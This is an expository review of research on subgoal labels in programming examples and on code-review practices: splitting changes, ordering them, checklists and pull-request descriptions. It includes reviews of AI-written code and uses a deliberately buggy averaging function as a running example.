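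For an experienced programmer who recognizes the averaging function at once, its three labels add no new information. They may even get in the way if the programmer would have divided the code differently, because reconciling the two divisions takes effort. Margulieux and colleagues also think that labels probably do not help people who already know how to solve a problem. They believe this is why students without labels had nearly caught up by the exams, although the exams also differed from the quizzes in other ways.

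In the programming studies, however, the benefit of labels did not simply decline with experience. In the university course, labels seemed to help about as much on later quizzes as on earlier ones, though only 97 students took all five. By the later quizzes, the students knew more about programming in general, but each quiz covered a procedure they had just learned. The computer science teachers knew more about computing than the undergraduates, but they also gained more from labels. They were new to App Inventor, and their general knowledge may have helped them use the labels.

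Whether labels help may therefore depend more on how well readers know the material than on how many years they have worked. A senior developer does not need a label to recognize a loop that computes an average. But the same developer could be a novice in an unfamiliar payment system, where even simple code may follow business rules that nobody could guess from the syntax. There, the developer would learn something new from a label such as "Charge again only if the bank never replied."

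Labels for experts may also need to cover more material. Margulieux and colleagues predict this for students. In their example, a beginner in algebra may need "put matching terms on one side", while a calculus student can treat solving for the variable as a single subgoal within a longer problem. Similarly, an experienced reviewer might be better served by one label for the whole averaging function than by three inside it. None of these studies tested labels of different sizes on professional programmers.

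### From solving new problems to finding errors

Students in these studies learn from an example they can assume is correct, and the researchers then test them on something else. A reviewer has to judge the text itself, usually with the labels still in view. None of the six programming studies asked people to find errors in someone else's code, so they provide no direct evidence on whether labels help reviewers locate errors or avoid false alarms.

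Some of the benefit could still carry over, because a reviewer who knows what a passage is for can compare that purpose with what the passage does. Suppose the condition in the averaging function were `r >= 0` instead of `r > 0`. Readings of zero would then raise the count without raising the total, and the average could come out too low. A reviewer could catch the error by checking the condition against the label "add up and count the positive readings". But the label helps only if the reviewer makes the comparison, and students who study correct examples get no practice in checking whether the steps match their label.

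Labels that describe how to read code might encourage more checking. The university course had a separate set of these, with instructions to identify where a loop starts and stops and then write down its values on every pass. Following these steps would catch many mistakes, but it would reveal the missing guard only if the reviewer thought to try a list with no positive readings.

The App Inventor study suggests another way labels could help with missing code. Students who had studied a complete example, with every necessary part labeled, were less likely to forget to define the variable. Labels on faulty code cannot help in this way, because they name only the parts its author included. But a reviewer who had learned from an example with the label "handle the case with no positive readings" might notice that nothing in the averaging function does this, even if the label does not appear in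 the code under review.

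## What happens when readers write the labels themselves

Readers can also write the labels themselves. In the averaging function, a reader would look at the loop, decide what it is for, and write something like "add up and count the positive readings" above it. In experiments, programming students who wrote labels sometimes did better than those who were given them, depending on which practice problems came with the lesson. The students who wrote labels did no better on the one test that resembled checking code.

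### Why writing might help, and what it costs

The main argument for writing labels comes from research on self-explanation, which means using what you already know to work out why something is so. *Finding the Best Types of Guidance for Constructing Self-Explanations of Subgoals* (Margulieux and Catrambone, 2018) reviews this research, which shows that people learn more from worked examples when they explain the steps to themselves, but that only about one learner in ten does so without a prompt. Learners who are prompted seem to gain as much as those who explain spontaneously, and a blank space for a label is one way to prompt them.

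A second argument is that people remember information better when they produce it than when they receive it, which is called the generation effect. One proposed reason is that producing information and recalling it later use similar mental processes. The effect could help a reviewer, who has to remember what the loop produced when reading the division below it.

The psychologist Michelene Chi ranked ways of learning by what learners do with the material. Passive learners only receive it, for instance by reading a supplied label. Active learners also do something with it, such as choosing a label from a list. Constructive learners produce something not in the material, such as a label of their own, and interactive learners do this with someone else. Chi found that learning improved with each step from passive to interactive.

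Writing labels also has drawbacks. Many learners avoid self-explanation because it takes a lot of effort, particularly when they know little about the subject. Readers compose the label with the same working memory they use to follow the code, so writing it adds to their load, though the effort may be worthwhile.

A reader may also write a wrong label and go on believing it. Margulieux and Catrambone cite a 2002 study by Alexander Renkl in which learners did better when they could check their explanations against short correct ones. Renkl argued that without such a check, people may think they understand and keep repeating the same mistake. One student in Margulieux and Catrambone's own experiment wrote the label "Select/drag", which describes the mouse actions, for some steps whose purpose was to set the properties of a button or picture.

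### The first experiment with loops

*Subgoals, Context, and Worked Examples in Learning Computing Problem Solving* (Morrison, Margulieux and Guzdial, 2015) compared lessons without labels, lessons with supplied labels and lessons in which students wrote the labels themselves. The students came from introductory programming courses at an American technical university and had not yet formally studied while loops, which repeat as long as a condition holds. They studied three worked examples in pseudocode, a simplified notation for programs, and solved a practice problem after each one.

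One group saw plain examples. Another saw the steps grouped under labels such as "Initialize Variables" and "Determine Loop Condition". The label writers saw the steps grouped the same way, but with blanks to fill in, marked "Label 1", "Label 2" and so on. Steps with the same purpose had the same number in every example, and the researchers encouraged students to improve their labels as they learned more. The label writers practiced writing labels beforehand, while everyone else practiced verbal analogies (water is to thirst as food is to hunger).

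The supplied and written labels went with the same groups of steps, so apart from the extra training, comparing them shows the effect of who wrote the labels. But no group saw the steps divided without labels, so when students with labels outperformed students without them, the division itself could have been the reason.

The researchers also varied the practice problems. Half the students in each group got the same story as in the example with new numbers, such as averaging another set of quiz scores. The other half got a new story that used the same procedure, such as averaging amounts of money. A new story is harder because students must work out which parts of the two problems correspond.

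This made six groups of 11 students. The test had four new programming problems, scored at one point per correct line, for a maximum of 44.

| Labels in the lesson | Practice with the same story | Practice with a new story |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 11.1 |
| Supplied | 12.1 | 25.5 |
| Written by the student | 25.5 | 17.5 |

Neither the labels nor the type of practice had a reliable effect on its own, but the effect of each depended on the other (an interaction). Readers given labels scored 13 points higher when the practice had a new story than when it had the same story, a statistically reliable difference. Readers who wrote their own labels scored 8 points higher with the same story, but that difference was not reliable. Morrison and colleagues called their answers "mixed" because of this pattern.

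They suggest that supplied labels and a familiar story made the practice so easy that students overestimated how much they understood. With a new story, students had to compare the two problems, and the supplied labels guided them. Students who wrote their own labels were already thinking hard, so a new story may have been too much for them.

The load ratings do not support this explanation. Students filled in the ten-statement questionnaire for programming lessons right after the instruction, and no group reported significantly higher load, not even the label writers with new stories. The researchers acknowledge that the questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough. The lesson times fit their explanation better, because the label writers with new stories took the longest. Students without labels were the fastest, so supplied labels did not save time.

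Many students dropped out or skipped tasks. The researchers analyzed 66 of 96 participants, after excluding those who had not attempted every task, those who already knew too much, and some at random to make the groups equal. Among the 11 label writers with new stories, only six completed the final multiple-choice test. If writing labels discourages less determined students, the results of those who remain will make the method look better than it is.

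### What the students wrote

In *Training Learners to Self-Explain*, Margulieux, Morrison and colleagues (2016) added students from a second university, for a total of 120, or 20 per group. Students who received labels now scored 7.8 points higher on average than those without, and students who wrote them scored 8.6 points higher, both reliable differences. The best groups were the same as before, but the interaction was weaker and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

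Of the 40 students who wrote their own labels, 27 used details from the story, as in "Establish container to hold tips" for an example about a restaurant server. The other 13 wrote general labels such as "Create variables".

Among students who practiced with the same story, the type of label made no difference. Among those who practiced with a new story, students with general labels averaged 31.4 points, the highest of the six groups. Students with specific labels averaged 12.1, about as low as those with no labels, presumably because a label written for one story, such as one about tips, doesn't help much with a problem about something else, such as rainfall.

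Only eight students wrote general labels and practiced with new stories. Students with higher grades were also more likely to write general labels, so the labels may have reflected ability as much as they caused learning. Margulieux and colleagues advise against combining label writing with new stories until researchers can predict who will succeed.

Reviewers probably need specific labels, whether they write or receive them, because they have to compare each label with the requirement for the particular code they are reviewing.

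### A replication with more experienced students

In *Learning Loops*, Morrison, Decker and Margulieux repeated the experiment with 100 students at another technical university, most of whom were studying game design or interactive media. About half were in introductory courses and had learned about loops roughly two weeks earlier. The other 49 were in a later course and had studied programming for at least a semester.

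The replication included only 27 novices, because 24 of the introductory students scored too high on the pre-test. The interaction appeared again. As in the first experiment, students with supplied labels averaged higher with new stories (31.2) than with the same story (18.4), but there were only ten of them and the difference was not reliable.

The result for written labels is unclear. The paper concludes that students who wrote labels did best when they practiced with the same story, but it reports averages of 18.0 for the same story and 37 for a new one. Either the averages or the conclusion must be wrong. Only six students wrote labels in this comparison, so it would be weak evidence in either direction.

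Because pre-test scores were high, the researchers looked at which computing courses students had taken in high school. In the introductory courses, students who had taken one wrote better code than those who had not. In the later course, students without a school course had caught up at writing code, but not clearly at solving a Parsons problem, in which students put shuffled pieces of a correct program in order. The finding is also a reason for some caution about the label results, because in groups of a few students, one or two extra people with a school course could noticeably raise the average.

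The students in the later course are a better comparison for reviewers, who generally know how a loop works. Those given labels wrote better code than both those with no labels and those who wrote their own. On the Parsons problem, the label writers did worse than both other groups. The researchers think this may be expertise reversal. Students who could already write loops had to stop and name steps they normally handled without thinking.

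### The three groups of students together

Morrison, Margulieux and Decker (2020), in *The curious case of loops*, pooled the data from 220 students across all three universities. The paper reuses the earlier results, so it doesn't independently confirm them, but the larger sample gives better estimates. The interaction remained in the pooled data. The table shows the differences in average programming score, again out of 44.

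| Comparison | Practice with the same story | Practice with a new story |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied labels compared with none | 1.6 lower (p = 0.64) | 7.6 higher (p = 0.01) |
| Written labels compared with none | 4.8 higher (p = 0.15) | 1.5 higher (p = 0.64) |
| Written labels compared with supplied | 6.4 higher (p = 0.02) | 6.1 lower (p = 0.06) |

Labels that readers wrote themselves were not reliably better than no labels with either type of practice. They were reliably better than supplied labels only when the practice used the same story, and that result is doubtful. The paper gives a standard error of 3.5 points for the 6.4-point difference, which implies a p-value of about 0.07, not the reported 0.02. The best-supported benefit in the table is therefore from supplied labels with varied practice.

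Morrison and colleagues treat the two best combinations as equally good and suggest choosing between them based on the students. Students who learn quickly or already explain things to themselves may benefit more from writing labels, while struggling or unmotivated students may do better with supplied ones.

The other two tests found no effect of labels. One was a Parsons problem, on which students with supplied labels did better in the first experiment but not in the pooled data. The other was a multiple-choice test in which students traced code to work out its output. This test is the closest of the three to a review, because a reviewer can find the division by zero by tracing what happens when no reading is positive. Students averaged only 2.4 out of 5, whichever lesson they had taken. The researchers doubted that the test worked well, because students who had already studied loops did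 no better on it.

Load ratings averaged 40.9 out of 100 and again did not differ reliably between the groups. The researchers note that some students did better without finding the work harder. But the total load rating combines ratings of difficulty with ratings of learning, so a change in one could hide a change in the other.

Time did differ. These are the average minutes for the whole session, including the tests.

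| Labels in the lesson | Practice with the same story | Practice with a new story |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 59 |
| Supplied | 72 | 67 |
| Written by the student | 71 | 79 |

The extra time did not always improve scores. With the same story, students given labels spent 20 minutes longer than students without labels and scored no better. Some students who wrote their own labels seem to have got stuck. Six of those with new stories took 100 minutes or more, compared with one to three people in each of the other groups.

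### When hints and feedback help

Students in the loop experiments got no feedback on the labels they wrote. Margulieux and Catrambone tested whether such feedback would make writing labels more worthwhile. They had 250 college students with little programming experience learn App Inventor, the drag-and-drop language from the earlier studies of supplied labels. Everyone followed one long worked example to make an app that played musical sounds. The example's steps served five subgoals, each of which came up three to eight times.

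Some students received the labels, and others chose them from a list of the five correct ones. The rest wrote their own, with different amounts of help:

- Students with the most help saw the steps already grouped, with the same number on groups that had the same purpose. They also got hints, such as that every group marked "Function 1" had to do with parts of the app.
- Others saw the numbered groups without the hints.
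- Students with the least help saw an undivided list of steps and had to find the groups themselves before naming them.

Half of each group then got a second copy of the example, with the researchers' own labels, as feedback. People who had chosen or written labels could compare these with their own. The split made ten groups of 25 people.

In *Using subgoal learning and self-explanation to improve programming education*, students who wrote their own labels solved new problems best when they had either hints or feedback, but not both. Those who got both did no better than students who were given the labels. So writing labels isn't always better than reading them. It worked when students had enough help to find good labels but still had something to work out.

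It is less clear why the combination failed. The students did not know feedback was coming until they had finished writing, so it can't have made them put less effort into their labels. In an earlier study by Schworm and Renkl, learners did worse when they could look up correct explanations, apparently because they made less effort to produce their own. Margulieux and Catrambone had expected that students with hints would not need feedback, but that would not explain why feedback removed the benefit. Perhaps a second set of labels in different words confused students who had already found good ones.

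Students may also benefit from seeing their own labels again. In a further experiment, reported in *Scaffolding problem solving with learners' own self explanations of subgoals*, Margulieux and Catrambone gave some learners their own explanations to use while solving practice problems. These learners did better on a later test than learners who got an expert's explanations or none. This would be a reason for reviewers to keep their own labels visible while checking the code.

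### Tools for writing labels

*Learning from Teaching Assistants to Program with Subgoals* (Lee, Myung and colleagues, 2023) briefly describes two of several tools that help people write subgoals. Crowdy collects labels from people watching introductory videos about web programming, so that later viewers can use them. AlgoSolve shows novices examples of their peers' labels to help them write better ones.

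Lee and colleagues tested a third approach, in which a teaching assistant discusses the subgoals with the learner. They recruited 20 people in Korea with little or no programming experience. Half worked with a human assistant and half with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. The learners first divided each task into subgoals, then wrote code for each one, then combined and tested the pieces. The researchers told both kinds of assistant to correct subgoals that seemed wrong but not to suggest ones the learner hadn't mentioned.

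Learners with the AI assistant worked faster, attempted more tasks and had scores comparable to those of learners without it. But everyone wrote subgoals, so the experiment shows that an AI assistant can support writing them but doesn't test whether writing them helps. The assistant was also not supposed to name subgoals that the learner forgot. A review tool with the same rule might help a developer reword "compute the average" but would not point out that nothing handles a list without positive readings.

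These learners also wrote their subgoals before there was any code, while the students in the loop experiments wrote labels for existing code, and a reviewer could do either.

### From students to reviewers

As in the studies of supplied labels, nobody in these experiments had to find errors in someone else's work. The argument that reviewers should write labels therefore depends on how similar reviewing is to what the students did.

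Students study correct examples, so every step they explain has a good reason behind it. A reviewer who looks for a reason behind a faulty step may invent one and become more confident that the step is correct.

Better memory is one of the main benefits of producing information, but it also matters less to reviewers, who may never need to write a similar function. Writing labels is mainly useful to them if it makes them read more carefully. It might not, since learners often paraphrase other people's explanations instead of producing their own. Paraphrasing would be especially easy with a reasoning trace, where the model may already have written "now I will compute the average".

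Experiments on cognitive forcing functions are closer to a reviewer's situation. These measures make people think before they accept a suggestion, for example by requiring them to make their own decision before they see an AI system's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared three of these measures with ordinary AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The measures made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

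Writing a label could work similarly, because it interrupts a quick approval and requires the reviewer to commit to an interpretation. The results also suggest that reviewers might dislike writing labels even if it helps them, so their opinion would be a poor guide to its value. However, Buçinca and colleagues studied people making decisions with AI advice, not people searching a long text for a faulty step. And a reviewer who labels existing code has already seen the AI's answer, so the label may just repeat the AI's view of the problem.

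### Labeling the averaging function

Suppose a reviewer gets the averaging function with its parts marked but not named, as in the loop experiments. The function must return the average of the positive readings, or None when no reading is positive.

```python
def average_positive(readings):
    # label 1: ________
    total = 0
    count = 0

    # label 2: ________
    for r in readings:
        if r > 0:
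            total = total + r
            count = count + 1

    # label 3: ________
    average = total / count
    return average
```

The reviewer writes three accurate labels: "start the sum and the count at zero", "add up and count the positive readings" and "divide the sum by the count". Writing the third may lead the reviewer to ask whether the count can be zero. If it doesn't, the reviewer still has to compare the labels with the requirement, and the result depends on whether they start from the labels or the requirement.

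A reviewer who starts from the labels asks whether each part belongs in the function. Each one does, because an average needs a sum, a count and a division, so nothing looks wrong and the reviewer approves the code.

A reviewer who starts from the requirement looks for a label that matches each clause. The second and third labels cover the average of the positive readings. No label covers returning None, so the reviewer knows something may be missing. But supplied labels would allow the same check. Writing the labels helps here only if it makes the reviewer more likely to compare them with the requirement, or more careful in doing so.

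Writing the label has a clearer advantage when existing code does something slightly different from what its author intended. If the condition were `r >= 0`, a reviewer who described the loop accurately would write "add up and count the readings that are zero or more", which doesn't match "positive" in the requirement. A supplied label might be "positive readings" because the author intended that, and the reviewer might believe it.

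This works only if reviewers describe what the code does. Someone who has just read the requirement might label the last part "return the average, or None if there isn't one" because the requirement calls for it. The label would then hide the missing guard, and the reviewer might later rely on it instead of rereading the code. Students in the experiments could discover a bad label by comparing it with the researchers' version, but a reviewer has nothing to compare against, so the best check is to work through the part with a specific input. With the readings −2 and −5, total and count both stay at zero, and the last part divides zero by zero.

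That check also locates the error, whereas an unmatched clause shows only that some behavior may be missing. A reviewer who stops before the check could raise a false alarm. Suppose the author had written the last part in one line, as `return total / count if count else None`. This code is correct, but a reviewer could label it "compute the average", see that no label mentions None, and report a missing guard.

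Reviewers can also write the labels before looking at the code, as the learners in Lee and colleagues' study did. From the requirement alone, a reviewer might list "add up and count the positive readings", "return None if there are none" and "otherwise return the average". They would then look for the code for each part and find none for the second. This is closer to deciding before seeing an AI's suggestion, and experienced reviewers already do something similar when they compare a change with the solution they expected. But it takes more knowledge, because the reviewer must think of the right parts without seeing the code. It also works less well if the author solved the problem in an unexpected but valid way.

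Any of these methods takes a minute or two for nine lines. In a change of several hundred lines, a reviewer might have to write dozens of labels, many of them for code they understand at a glance. The results from the later programming course suggest this could do more harm than good. It may be better to write labels only for passages whose purpose is unclear, or where a mistake would be serious.

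## Splitting and describing code changes for reviewers

A change of several hundred lines would need dozens of labels, so teams usually start by dividing it into larger parts and describing its purpose. Researchers have tested some of these practices on people reviewing code with known defects, which let them count the defects reviewers found and the false alarms they raised. The studies of programming students did not count either.

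### Four ways to divide a change

Suppose a developer adds the missing guard to the averaging function, so that it returns None when no reading is positive. The same change adds a weekly report that uses the function, and renames a variable in ten other files. This is the end of the function, followed by the new report:

```python
# readings.py, end of average_positive
    if count == 0:
        return None
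    return total / count

# report.py
def weekly_line(readings):
    average = average_positive(readings)
    return "Average: " + str(round(average, 1))
```

The function is now correct, and the report looks fine on its own. But Python cannot round None, so the report crashes in any week without a positive reading. Software engineers call this a delocalized defect, because finding it requires, or is much easier with, combined knowledge of several parts of the code.

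Review tools already divide changes by file, with no effort from the author. They usually list the files alphabetically. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli point out in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* that this leaves reviewers to work out how the parts connect. In this example, several of the renamed files could be listed between the function and the report.

Reviewers can also read a change one commit at a time. A commit is a saved step in the author's work, usually with a short message. Commits show how the author built the change, but a later commit may replace code from an earlier one, so the reviewer may study lines that aren't in the final version.

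Dividing by purpose, or untangling, separates the renaming from the new behavior. The reviewer can then skim the renaming for consistency and read the rest closely. But the two parts may affect each other. For example, if the report still used a variable's old name, neither part would look wrong by itself.

Finally, the author can submit a series of small pull requests, each building on the last. The reviewer has less to consider at a time and can object to the function before anyone builds a report on it. However, a reviewer who approves the function on Monday may forget by Thursday that it can return None, or a different colleague may review the report.

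### An experiment on separating mixed changes

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues tested whether dividing a code change by purpose helps reviewers. They recruited 12 professional developers, 10 master's students and 6 doctoral students. The participants first added three features to a small Java arcade game so they would know the code before reviewing it.

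The change they reviewed had about 100 lines in seven files. It gave one of the game's enemies new behavior and moved a method from the separate enemy classes into their shared parent class. Moving the method was a refactoring, or reorganizing code without changing what it does. The researchers combined these two because earlier work had found that refactoring mixed with new features is especially hard to review. They also planted three defects.

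Half the participants, chosen at random within each level of experience, got all the changes in one pull request, and the other half got two, one for each purpose. They worked where and when they liked, with no time limit, while software recorded their screens.

| Outcome | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 per group | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
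| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |
| Average time to the first defect | 5.8 minutes | 5.0 minutes | 0.79 |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically reliable. For example, one reviewer of the mixed change complained that a loop never used a variable, although the variable controlled how many times the loop ran. Another wanted to change a method, wrongly believing that only one class used it.

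The recordings suggest that reviewers of the separate changes made fewer such mistakes because they more often opened related files to see what the new code called or what called it. Reviewers of the mixed change often went straight from working out its purpose to judging whether it was correct. They found eight defects this way but also raised three of their six false alarms.

The evidence for this benefit is weak. It rests on seven false alarms in total, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several outcomes. A standard adjustment for the three comment counts would require a p-value below about 0.017. The lead researcher also classified all the comments.

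The researchers tested understanding by asking people how much they agreed with four statements about the purpose of the change, one of which was false. Both groups generally answered correctly. But the questions were fairly easy, and someone could know that a change refactors some methods without knowing whether the refactoring is correct.

The groups also rated the change as similarly hard to understand and navigate, although those with separate pull requests agreed more that it was logically divided and clearly structured.

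di Biase and colleagues had expected larger benefits. They suggest that reviewers can cope with a mixed change of this size, and that the harm might appear with larger changes or when someone reviews many changes a day. Regular developers of the game might also have found the mixture more confusing than these participants did. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in defects found.

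They suggest that switching between two pull requests canceled out any savings in review time, or that reviewers spent the time they saved exploring related code. They rejected the explanation that reviewers found the defects sooner and then filled the remaining time with minor comments, because the groups took about equally long to find the defects.

The result partly agrees with earlier work. According to di Biase and colleagues, Tao and Kim (2015) found that students did better on review tasks when the changes were separate, and took about as long as with combined changes. GitHub gives every pull request a title, so splitting a change into several pull requests also names the parts. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the division or the extra title led to the more careful reading.

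Splitting might also discourage reviewers from looking over the whole change first. Di Biase and colleagues cite two eye-tracking studies, by Uwano and colleagues and by Sharif and colleagues, in which people who spent longer reading all the code before studying the details found defects faster. Reviewers of a split change can still read all the code first, but they have to decide to look at the other parts.

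### Defects that span several parts

The crash in the weekly report depends on two files, so finding it should take more working memory than finding a misspelled message. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested this in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019) with 50 participants, 46 of them professionals. Each participant reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor. The changes contained 22 defects, six of which were delocalized, meaning that they depended on more than one part of the code.

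In the small change, for example, a method for moving a column took the old position and then the new one, but the code that called it passed them in the opposite order. Each line looked reasonable on its own, so a reviewer had to compare the two to notice the mistake.

After the reviews, 45 participants took a working memory test in which they memorized sequences of letters and solved arithmetic problems between the letters. People with higher scores tended to find more delocalized defects. The correlation was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both measures put people in the same order. For the other defects, it was −0.01.

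A good working memory seemed to help but wasn't enough. Some people with high scores found few delocalized defects, and time spent reviewing was more strongly related than working memory to how many a person found. Baum and colleagues find this encouraging because it means reviewers with average working memory can still do valuable work.

If these defects are hard to find because reviewers must hold several parts in mind, then where a change is split matters. Showing the function and the report together would let the reviewer see both halves of the defect at once. Separating them would make each part simpler, but the reviewer would have to remember how they connect.

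Baum and colleagues also compared how often people found swapped values in the small change and in one of the large ones. Of the 25 people who got that large change as their first large review, 19 found the swap in the small change, while nine found one of the two swaps in the large change and eight found the other. The results were similar for the people who reviewed it last.

This supports the common advice to keep changes small, but not quite the advice to split large ones. The small change was a complete piece of work with 31 lines on screen, but someone reviewing a large change in ten pieces still has to read all of it. The small change also always came first, when reviewers were fresh. By the second large review, they spent an average of 21 minutes, down from 30, and found 3.0 defects, down from 3.7. A long series of small pull requests could tire reviewers in the same way.

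Reviewers' existing knowledge also affects how much they have to hold in mind. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Crk and colleagues (2016) that recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes while people read code, and found signs of lower load in more experienced programmers. This fits the idea that experience lets people treat a familiar pattern as a single chunk. A clear name might help a reader recognize the pattern, but comparing people with different experience does not test that. Signs of lower load also cannot show whether a reader checked the code or only recognized it.

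### The order of the parts

Review tools show the parts of a divided change in some order, and many reviewers follow it. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers began with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in the list. *First Come First Served* (2022) suggests that reviewers may therefore have less attention and working memory left by the time they reach the last files.

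Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli's 2017 theory of how to order code changes for review has two main rules. A tool should put related parts as close together as possible and give reviewers information before they need it. If the rules conflict, the tool should prioritize keeping related parts together. Closely related parts should form a unit, and the tool should make the grouping obvious to reviewers.

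For the averaging change, this would put the function first and the report immediately after it. The reviewer would learn that the function can return None just before seeing the code that rounds its result. Under the theory, the renamed files could go before or after this pair, but should not go between them.

The 2019 experiment compared some of the best orders under this theory with some of the worst and found no reliable difference in how many defects people found per hour. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, but only 50 finished all three reviews. They think the overall pattern fits the theory's prediction that a better order sometimes helps and never harms, but the data are too weak to confirm it. They also cite a study by Geffen and Maoz in which people tended to understand code more efficiently when methods that call each other were close together,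 but that difference was not statistically reliable either.

### Checklists that divide the review itself

Researchers later tested checklists on the same three changes with 70 developers from an outsourcing company in India. One group reviewed the code however they liked. Another had an 18-item checklist beside the code. A third had a guided checklist, which highlighted one class or method at a time and showed only the questions that applied to it, so it combined prompts with segmenting. After each review, the developers rated how demanding the task was and how much effort they had put in.

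On the most complex change, people with the ordinary checklist reported lower load and found more defects per minute than people without a checklist, as cognitive load theory predicts. The guided checklist was supposed to reduce load further, but it did not detectably change the ratings. It was linked to better results on the small change, though not after the researchers adjusted for stress, hours already worked and review time. On one large change, the adjusted results were slightly worse with the guided checklist than with no checklist. People using it also took about half an hour longer on average.

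The researchers suspect that the guided version was too restrictive. Reviewers who had to answer questions about each method in turn could not easily follow a suspicion from one file to another. A tool that divides the work for reviewers may therefore make delocalized defects harder to find.

All three groups did badly, which makes these results uncertain. On average, they found 12.5% of the defects in the small change and 7.5% and 2.4% in the two large ones. A rate of 2.4% means that about one reviewer in four found a single defect. More than 70% of the developers did not regularly review code, and many could not answer basic questions about what the changes did.

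People who reported higher load also did better on the small change. The researchers think finding defects took real effort, so people who reported lower load may have been less engaged.

Checklists still have an advantage over labels, because they can direct attention to something missing. The question "Can any divisor be zero?" would lead the reviewer to the original error in the averaging function, and "Can this function return None, and does every caller handle that?" would lead to the crash in the report. But someone has to think of these questions in advance, and a long list takes time to answer.

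### How people review AI-written pull requests

The participants in these experiments reviewed code changes under test conditions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, and found that 61% received no review.

That figure alone is misleading about how people treat AI-written code, because many projects also leave human-written changes unreviewed. The fairer comparison uses only projects with both AI-written and human-written changes in the data.

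| Type of review | AI-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In these projects, AI-written changes were slightly more likely than human-written ones to receive a review. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of both kinds of change, but how people took part differed more. They reviewed AI-written changes mostly alongside AI tools, and 26% of their comments on these changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% of their comments on human-written changes.

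Duma and colleagues sorted comments with simple text patterns and put everything that was not an instruction or an automated message into one category, so a detailed objection to the design counts the same as "thanks". The data measure how often people took part, but not how carefully they read the code or how many defects they missed.

AI-written changes may also require more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that the code had more problems, that reviewers were more suspicious, or that agents were slower to understand what reviewers wanted.

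### What reviewers want before they start

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Most said they have had more changes to review since such requests became common. The researchers use "reviewability" to mean whether a change has enough context and evidence, a limited enough scope, and a responsible enough person behind it to be worth reviewing. Correct code can still be hard to review if nobody explains why it is needed.

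The reviewers chose from a list of reasons for postponing or skipping an AI-written pull request. These were the most common:

- 65% chose a vague or generic AI-generated description.
- 51% chose a very large request without clear divisions, and the same share chose missing tests when the code's behavior had changed.
- 46% chose unfamiliar code without context or a rationale.

Reviewers therefore seem to value both dividing a change and describing its purpose. In written answers, some said they had set their own rules. One no longer reviewed broad AI-generated refactoring in one pass and asked for smaller stages, because the effort of reviewing grew so quickly with the size of the change.

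Others described having to reconstruct the thinking behind a change. One reviewer said that with a human author, "it is easy to infer the thought process". A colleague who adds a strange-looking condition usually has a reason for it, and the reviewer can ask what it was. With AI-written code, the person who submitted the change may not know the reason. An accurate statement of the change's purpose could save the reviewer much of this work, but a polished statement may only seem to save it.

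These answers show what reviewers believe they need, but they don't establish what helps reviewers find errors. People may also overstate how strict their habits are, and the researchers supplied the options in the list.

### Descriptions and what happens to the change

Several studies of GitHub have found links between a pull request's description and how reviewers respond to it. Watanabe and colleagues found that coding agents write descriptions in different ways, and that features of the description were associated with how reviewers engaged and whether the project accepted the change (cited in Rahman and colleagues). Pirouzkhah and colleagues found more engagement and more acceptance when the pull request's author stated what feedback they wanted (cited in Duma and colleagues). Gong and colleagues found that projects were less likely to accept AI-written changes whose descriptions did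 not match the code, and took longer over them (also cited in Duma and colleagues).

None of these links establishes that better descriptions improve reviews. An author who writes a careful description has probably also taken more care over the code. Small, routine changes are easier to describe clearly and to accept. Agents that write different descriptions also produce different code and may work on different kinds of tasks.

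Acceptance also doesn't measure whether reviewers check better, because a clear description could lead a project to accept good code sooner or make reviewers comfortable enough to accept bad code. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to show people the same defective change with different descriptions and count the defects they find.

A mismatch between a description and its code can be useful evidence. If the description of the averaging change includes the claim that the weekly report "handles weeks with no positive readings", a reviewer can look for the code that does this and find none. As with a subgoal label, the description helps in this way only if the reviewer compares it with the code.

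### Stating what each block is for, or only who wrote it

A description covers a whole pull request. A natural-language outline goes further by attaching a one-line statement of purpose to each block of code, much like the labels in the averaging function. A reviewer can read the lines in sequence as a summary, then open the blocks that need a closer look. For the weekly report, an outline might be:

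1. Get the average of the week's positive readings.
2. Round it to one decimal place and add it to the report.

Such an outline can help a reviewer find the relevant block with less searching, particularly in a long function. It could also expose the error here if the reviewer remembers that there may be no average and asks what the second step would round. But the outline does not mention None, and each line is a fair description of its block, so a reviewer who reads only the outline could easily miss the crash.

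If the model that wrote the code also writes the outline, both may contain the same misunderstanding. For example, a model that missed the case of a week without positive readings when writing the code would probably leave it out of the outline too. A different model or a person, writing the outline from the requirement alone, is more likely to include a step that the code lacks.

None of the review experiments above tested outlines, so we can only infer from studies of other things how outlines affect the defects and false alarms that reviewers report.

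Labels that identify code only as AI-written do not describe its purpose, so they cannot help a reviewer divide it into meaningful parts or compare it with a requirement. At most, they are a reason to review the code more carefully.

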